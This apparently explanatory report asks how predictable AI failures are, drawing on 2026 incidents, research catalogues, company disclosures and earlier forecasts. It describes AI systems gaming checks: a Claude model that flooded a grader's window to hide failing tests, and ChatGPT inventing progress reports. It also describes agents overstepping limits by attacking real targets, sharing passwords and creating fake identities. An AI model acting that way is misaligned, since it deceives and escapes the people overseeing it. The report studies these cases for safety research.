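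Outside testers ran into similar problems. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute started a routine test on 25 July with practice networks that imitate real ones. On 3 August the institute told OpenAI that some models had gone beyond the scope of the test. It had identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models.

The known causes lie partly in how people set up the tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four of its own incidents. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models were also partly to blame, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Fixing the connection prevents the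 same incident from recurring, but it doesn't explain where the recklessness came from or remove it.

### A grader that saw only the end of the record

Anthropic found a smaller case by monitoring its staff's use of Claude Opus 4.8 before release. A second model, the grader, decided whether Opus's work was finished. The grader received only the last 400 kilobytes of the record, and if it found signs of failing tests there, it had Opus continue working.

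Opus opened the script that produced this message and concluded that the grader was wrong, because some of the failing tests didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and generated a lot of clean output to push the earlier mentions of failure out of the grader's view. The system's designers presumably chose the grader's 400-kilobyte limit for convenience, without thinking of it as a weakness.

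Anthropic calls such attempts very rare. The monitoring also found attempts to get round a block on certain websites, in less than 0.01 per cent of the responses it checked. The cause of the grader incident is unknown. During training, Opus 4.8 increasingly speculated in its written reasoning about how graders would assess its work, which would be consistent with the incident. But Anthropic found that the model misbehaved less overall than earlier models, so the speculation doesn't reliably lead to cheating. The system card also mentions that some early users reported the model kept telling them to go to bed, which is even harder to explain.

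### Driverless cars at a freeway closure

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. The company says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

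The company had good reason to expect safe driving on average. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Closed freeways make up a tiny share of those miles, so that figure, even if accurate, is little evidence of how safely the cars drive on them.

The training data may have caused the failure, because construction closures and police roadblocks are rare in ordinary driving. But a driverless car also depends on maps, sensors and instructions written by engineers, and any of these could have failed. Without a published cause, the case is evidence of a failure in an unusual situation, but only weak evidence about how the car's networks learned to drive.

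### Stories from researchers

People usually record a single case because they think it is worth telling. In machine learning, many such stories have circulated only by word of mouth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such stories from the work of more than 100 researchers. The scientists involved told 16 of them for the first time. The others come from interviews and publications, and the collectors sometimes contacted the scientists to check or add details. The collection follows one that Joel Lehman and colleagues published in 2020 about programs evolved by a kind of artificial selection.

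The stories include a game-playing agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to make it look as if it had succeeded, and a system that evaded human supervision of a physical task. Some of the surprises were successes. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played its famous Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some experts thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game.

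Many of these systems used reinforcement learning, in which an agent generates its own experience and so can find a loophole that appears in no example. Reading a dataset in advance would not have revealed such a loophole, though reading the reward function carefully might have.

Dharna and colleagues excluded nearly all staged tests from their collection, such as tests of whether a model will blackmail someone, because they wanted behaviour that emerged while researchers were working on something else. This makes the surprises more genuine, but contributors still chose which stories to tell, and people are more likely to remember a funny or clever failure than a dull one. The collection also has no count of the projects in which nothing surprising happened, so it can't be used to estimate how often surprises occur.

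### Automated searches for strange answers

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched six open models for unexpected answers and published more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour, with over 175,000 annotated transcripts. In each pattern, a group of similar prompts leads a model to do the same strange thing.

The search started from broad kinds of bad behaviour, such as harming the user, spreading misinformation or misrepresenting what the model has done. One method used a model's internal numbers to adjust prompts step by step until the behaviour appeared. Another generated and tested a huge number of prompts. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, then answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each response to decide whether it showed the behaviour.

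The early lists had gaps, and the search kept finding responses that they misclassified. Under the first list for self-harm, for example, advice to put ice on one's skin counted as harmful. People therefore reviewed samples of the results, and an AI agent revised each list until the judge consistently agreed with the reviewers. The researchers then sampled many responses to the prompts in each pattern. Some behaviours appeared in about 1 per cent of responses and others in nearly all of them.

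Many of the prompts look innocent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. A model called Inkling recommended baking soda to someone cleaning a kitchen floor, then made a sexual advance. Another user described how medical bills were ruining his family and asked how to help them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told him to end his life and gave him the number of a crisis line in the same response.

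Chowdhury and colleagues say they don't yet have good explanations for these answers. They published the prompts partly so that others could look for the causes by changing parts of a prompt, tracing the behaviour to training data or examining the models' internal activity.

The catalogue covers only answers to a single message, so it leaves out problems that build up over a long conversation and anything a model does as an agent with tools. It also leaves out the closed models most people use and kinds of behaviour nobody thought to search for. The number of patterns depends on how long the search ran and how finely the researchers grouped the prompts, so it doesn't measure how badly the models behave. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models studied, so it may have missed faults in its own answers.

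### Conversations that turn sour

OpenAI has tried to find problems in real use without listing them in advance. The method in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) is based on the idea that users react when a model lets them down, even if they don't realise what went wrong. Judge models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. They then assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused this, quote the evidence and score the problem's severity. A further step groups similar problems.

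ChatGPT promised one user that it would work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports, so the user waited for hours. Another user made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete some data from a spreadsheet, and the program deleted entire rows. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it. Each offer was harmless on its own, so testing one message at a time would probably have missed the problem.

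As a check, Sheahan compared the results for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The judges were not told what to look for, but they found differences that OpenAI already knew about from its own tests and from public comments, such as GPT-5's less friendly tone. More capable judges also agreed more closely with human experts about how serious each problem was.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. They are therefore worth searching for violations, but most violations may still be in other conversations. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 10 per cent of conversations, and 2 per cent of those contain a violation, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, 20 of the 1,000 in which the mood worsened would contain a violation, as would 90 of the other 9,000.

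The method is also badly suited to failures that users enjoy. The flattering version of GPT-4o pleased many people, so their mood would often have improved while the model was misbehaving. The search covers only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models.

### What companies disclose

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, summarises them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published the same day, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI is also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

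Disclosures like these can include evidence that no outsider could collect, such as behaviour during training or inside the company. But a case appears only if the company notices it and decides to publish it. Less than two weeks earlier, outside researchers had revealed an episode that OpenAI had not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had been edited about 20 times in the previous ten years. Someone had deleted the pages, and the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history.

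The new framework is voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like these, and argued for extending them. Companies may also find some cases harder to notice. OpenAI tested its Astra model and found that the model's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before.

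*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, another collection from 2026, shows how much such records depend on what companies choose to publish. Its compilers had an AI agent search public documents for incidents and kept every one described in enough detail, except those from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Of the 24 incidents found this way, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously. The compilers say the public descriptions are often so short that it is hard to judge how serious an incident was.

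These numbers depend on what each company publishes, so they don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. Anthropic publishes long system cards that describe individual incidents, and 13 of its 21 incidents came from the card for a single model, Mythos Preview. A company that published no such descriptions would not appear in the public part of the collection, no matter how its models behaved.

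## What the record of surprises says about the difficulty of prediction

Most of the failures in these collections surprised the people who built the systems, so it is tempting to conclude that the next ones will too. That may well be true, but a collection of surprises is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The argument has three premises:

1. Many failures of deep networks surprised their builders.
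2. A failure that surprised its builders was hard to foresee.
3. Future failures will be about as hard to foresee as past ones.

If all three hold, many future failures will be hard to foresee. But there is no total to compare "many" with, people can be surprised by things they could have foreseen, and the systems keep changing.

### Surprises get written up

People usually prevent or tolerate the failures they expect, and neither makes an interesting report. Suppose developers foresee 900 failures and prevent them all. Another 100 failures happen, of which the developers expected 20. People write up half of the 80 surprises but only a tenth of the 20 expected failures. The record then contains 40 surprises and 2 expected failures, so 95 per cent of it is surprises, although the developers foresaw 920 of the 1,000 failures. Developers who faced only those 100 failures, foresaw the same 20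 and prevented none would leave the same record.

A failure can also surprise people who could have foreseen it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before its April 2025 update but had no test for it. This is better evidence that the testing was incomplete than that the failure was hard to predict.

The public record is also incomplete. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September 2026. So there are many more failures than published cases, but we can't tell how many of these episodes were surprising, because most could be repeats of problems the companies already knew about.

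### How often nothing happened

A forecaster also needs to know how often a failure could have happened but didn't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published one of the few such counts after its agents attacked real targets during a hacking test. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the 44 runs with the other five models.

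Someone who predicted before every run that the agent would stay within bounds would have been right 92 per cent of the time and missed every failure. For Mythos 5 alone, the same prediction would have been right 79 per cent of the time. These figures are shaky because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

Most published cases don't include any count. When OpenAI halted the release of a model over safety concerns in September 2026, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, supported the decision but pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

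### Causes that look obvious afterwards

In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a historical conflict and judge how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had been told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people who hadn't been told. This *hindsight bias* makes failures look easier to foresee than they were. Selective reporting has the opposite effect.

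AISI's list of causes could give rise to the bias here by making the outcome seem almost inevitable. The task was hard, the agents were persistent, and some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. The agents also had open internet access, and nobody had told them not to use it against real people. But open internet access was common in such tests, most of the 122 runs went as intended, and some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Someone who had written the same list a week earlier could have warned that the set-up was risky, but could hardly have picked out the ten runs.

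Hindsight can also make old predictions look better than they were. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 404*, reports that three researchers updated a 2022 paper on misalignment with examples of behaviour it had warned about, such as models that recognise what they are and models that disable oversight. The warnings came before the examples, but the same people made the predictions and chose the matches, and some of the matches come from experiments designed to look for the predicted behaviour. Researchers are more likely to find a failure that someone has already named, because they know to look for it.

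### Why a new generation can surprise people

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, give a reason to expect more surprises that doesn't depend on how many there have been. When developers increase a language model's size, data and computing power together, its average error falls along a smooth curve, so they can forecast it before training. Particular abilities may not improve as smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, the version with 13 billion got 8 per cent right, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent right.

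Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. Any one ability contributes very little to the average. If the average covered 1,000 equally weighted tasks, a jump from 0 to 80 per cent on one of them would raise it by only 0.08 percentage points.

Some of these jumps may come from the scoring. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scores can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose an answer has three digits, all of which the model must get right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 20 to 43 to 93 per cent, its accuracy on whole answers rises from 0.8 to 8 to 80 per cent, much like GPT-3's. A forecaster who tracked single digits might have seen the jump coming, but would first have had to decide to track addition.

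Ganguli and colleagues also give an example of an ability that few people would have thought to test. They asked language models to predict whether people arrested in Florida would reoffend, a use they oppose. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent for COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, the model wrongly flagged Black people 2.21 times as often as white people when the prompt mentioned race, compared with 1.92 times as often for COMPAS.

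Nobody had built the model for this task. But its accuracy rose with size, and the bias rose smoothly above about 12 billion parameters, so anyone who had thought to check could have followed the trend. Prediction is difficult in this example because there are so many questions to ask.

Ganguli and colleagues' account weakens the third premise, since experience with small models may not carry over to large ones, but it doesn't make the conclusion less likely. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Better methods can also make failures easier to foresee, as they did for the tokens that GPT-3 couldn't repeat.

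### Hazards that nobody can list

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues argue in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that developers can't anticipate everything during training. A stop sign, to take one of their examples, may be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and a driver should ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each case is easy to understand once someone mentions it, but the list has no obvious end. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend building systems that can withstand unfamiliar events, and detectors that warn operators when something unusual happens.

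Hendrycks, in *Safety Engineering*, a chapter of a later textbook, describes black swans as "essentially unpredictable unknowns". If they are unpredictable by definition, we can't use the concept to work out what share of failures are black swans. The 2021 paper listed several hazards that later became real, including models that deceive people to win approval, hide their behaviour from monitors or carry out cyberattacks. This is consistent with Hendrycks's description, because a short list can cover broad kinds of failure without covering the situations in which they will occur.

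Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of that paper, is more hopeful about prediction. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he argues that forecasters who only extend current trends will miss new kinds of behaviour, and that they should also ask what an ideal optimiser would do in the same position. For example, a system optimised to produce likely text is not directly optimised to be truthful, so we should expect it to repeat common falsehoods.

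Steinhardt's *Anchor Weights for ML* gives current AI systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, and thought experiments 2. It also gives a hypothesis from one of these sources at least a 30 per cent chance of later gaining support from the other two, if an hour's thought can't strongly rule it out. Someone could test that figure by keeping a list of such hypotheses. Steinhardt expects real failures to resemble the thought experiments only loosely.

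### Forecasting deception

Steinhardt applied this approach in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), using two rules: an ability that would lower a model's training error will probably appear eventually, and complex strategies tend to replace simple ones as models grow. Steinhardt thought it more than 50 per cent likely that deception and long-range planning would lead future models to exploit flaws in their rewards. In one imagined example, a model creates fake accounts, uses them to post an answer on a web forum, and then cites that answer as evidence.

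The rules fit many abilities that models already had, but this is a weak test because Steinhardt knew about those abilities when choosing the rules. The first rule didn't clearly predict that large models would benefit from reasoning step by step, and Steinhardt used the second rule to explain that case.

Steinhardt also calculated why deception might appear with little warning. Suppose a rater gives a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, an undetected deception 6.5 and a detected one 1. If a deception goes undetected with probability p, its average score is

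6.5p + 1(1 − p).

This exceeds 6 only if p is above about 0.91. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage deception that works 90 per cent of the time and encourage deception that works 92 per cent of the time. Developers might see very few clumsy attempts before the successful ones began. In practice the change should be more gradual, because the chance of detection varies from question to question.

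### What researchers said after the 2026 incidents

Researchers disagreed about how new the incidents of 2026 were. AISI described the agents' actions as novel and more severe than it had anticipated. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute traced them to the old problem of systems reaching a goal by shortcuts their designers didn't intend. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell said. These views are compatible, because a familiar kind of failure can still be unexpectedly severe.

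Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, expected such incidents to happen "more and more" because similar behaviour had appeared at several companies, all of which have strong financial incentives to get rid of it. But Hobbhahn thought the science was too immature to show that the behaviour is inevitable.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating the incidents as one phenomenon. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their test environment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. Martin said the common factor was a lack of monitoring. Depending on how the incidents are grouped, that summer could count as one surprise or several.

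Fazl Barez told the Science Media Centre that tests can't show everything a model might do in a new situation. Barez added that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix the underlying cause.

Others felt vindicated. Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, recalls describing language models on Christmas Day 2022 as reckless and hard to control, and says the description has fit every model since. Many people would agree, but it is so broad that it is hard to say what evidence would have counted against it.

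### Predictions and outcomes

Researchers had named some of these kinds of failure years earlier. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues listed five practical safety problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. They imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its vision. The Claude model that pushed reports of failed tests out of its grader's view did something similar.

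Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described *deceptive alignment*. A model with a goal of its own might learn that training will change it if it scores badly, and so behave as its trainers want until that risk has passed. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, discussed failures that arise when several AI systems interact.

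The table compares these and other predictions with what had happened by December 2026.

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Specificity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Reward hacking | A kind of failure, with examples | Hit, though small cases were already known |
| April 2019 | Manheim | Failures among interacting AI systems | A broad kind | Loose hit: in 2026 OpenAI's agents shared exploits and passwords |
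| June 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues | Deceptive alignment | A kind, with a mechanism | Partial hit: a Claude model acted to protect its goals from training in an experiment |
| 2020 | Hasson and colleagues | Developing mathematics seems out of reach for direct-fit models | A broad ability | Miss, if the systems that proved new theorems count as direct-fit |
| 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues | AI cyberattacks and covert behaviour | Kinds, with severity described as speculative | Hit |
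| December 2022 | Marcus | Models will be reckless and hard to control | Very broad | Hit, as scored by Marcus |
| 2023 | Steinhardt | Deception and planning will lead to reward hacking | A kind, a probability and an example using fake accounts | Hit: an agent created fake identities in 2026, for a different purpose |
| Before July 2026 | AISI | Open internet access is an acceptable risk in hacking tests | A particular set-up | Miss |
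| Before GPT-5.4's release | Williams and colleagues | 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies | A kind, a model and a rate | Miss on the rate, which was 35.2 |

How well researchers seem to predict failures depends on which rows the table includes. Most of the broad predictions in it came true, while both judgements about particular systems were wrong, which suggests that researchers foresee kinds of failure much better than triggers. But calculator hacking was OpenAI's least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4, and its typical forecast was much closer. None of the broad predictions included a deadline, and nobody tried to predict when the first fake identities would appear, so the table shows very little about how well researchers predict timing.

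Predictions without deadlines also have many chances to come true. If each of 200 models has an independent 2 per cent chance of showing some kind of failure, the probability that at least one of them does is 98 per cent (1 − 0.98^200). Predicting which kind of failure a particular model will show is much harder. In Ye and colleagues' study, researchers barely beat guessing when they picked a dataset's side effect from a list of eight. So the gap may depend less on whether people predict kinds or triggers than on whether they predict a failure in some model eventually or in a particular model now.

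The early warnings were still useful. AISI says that such goal-directed deception was largely theoretical until recently, so the people who described it in 2019 and 2023 weren't just reporting what everyone could see. The fake accounts Steinhardt imagined match a detail of the real case that few people would have guessed, although his were meant to support an answer and the real ones were meant to get someone to approve malicious code.

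A list of predictions also leaves out the failures that nobody predicted. The table has no row for OpenAI's goblins or for the harmful answers that followed training on insecure code. Forecasters would probably look worse if we started from a list of failures and looked for earlier predictions of each.

### What a fair track record would need

Clark, also one of Ganguli's co-authors, has made a forecast that is easier to score because it has a model size and a deadline. In December 2024 Clark published a bet that by April 2025 someone would carry out a distributed training run, spread across several data centres, for a model with 30 billion parameters. In March 2025 Clark reported that the company Hugging Face was planning an even larger run, and thought the bet was close to being right. The wording still leaves open whether a run that started before the deadline but finished after it would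 count.

A fair record of failure forecasts would need the same kind of detail, along with a scoring rule fixed in advance. A forecaster might give a 30 per cent probability that an agent will contact someone outside the test in at least one of the next 100 runs of a named test. The Brier score could then measure accuracy over many such forecasts, including those where nothing went wrong. Someone also has to choose the models and tests before seeing any results, or the record will fill up with memorable cases again.

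Chen and colleagues' forecasting questions and OpenAI's comparisons before and after release meet many of these conditions, but only for failures on a fixed list. To measure how often failures are not on the list, forecasters could write down the kinds they expect before each release and give a probability to "something else". After the release, reviewers who haven't seen the forecasts would describe a random sample of the failures, and a separate group would match the descriptions to the list. A sample of 100 failures would give the share in "something else" to within about 10 percentage points. Repeating this for each generation of models would show whether the share was growing or shrinking.

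Forecasts can also change what happens. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, so a prediction that its agents will attack real targets again may turn out false because people acted on the warning. Forecasters could avoid part of this problem by predicting how often agents will attempt such attacks, including attempts that the new controls block.
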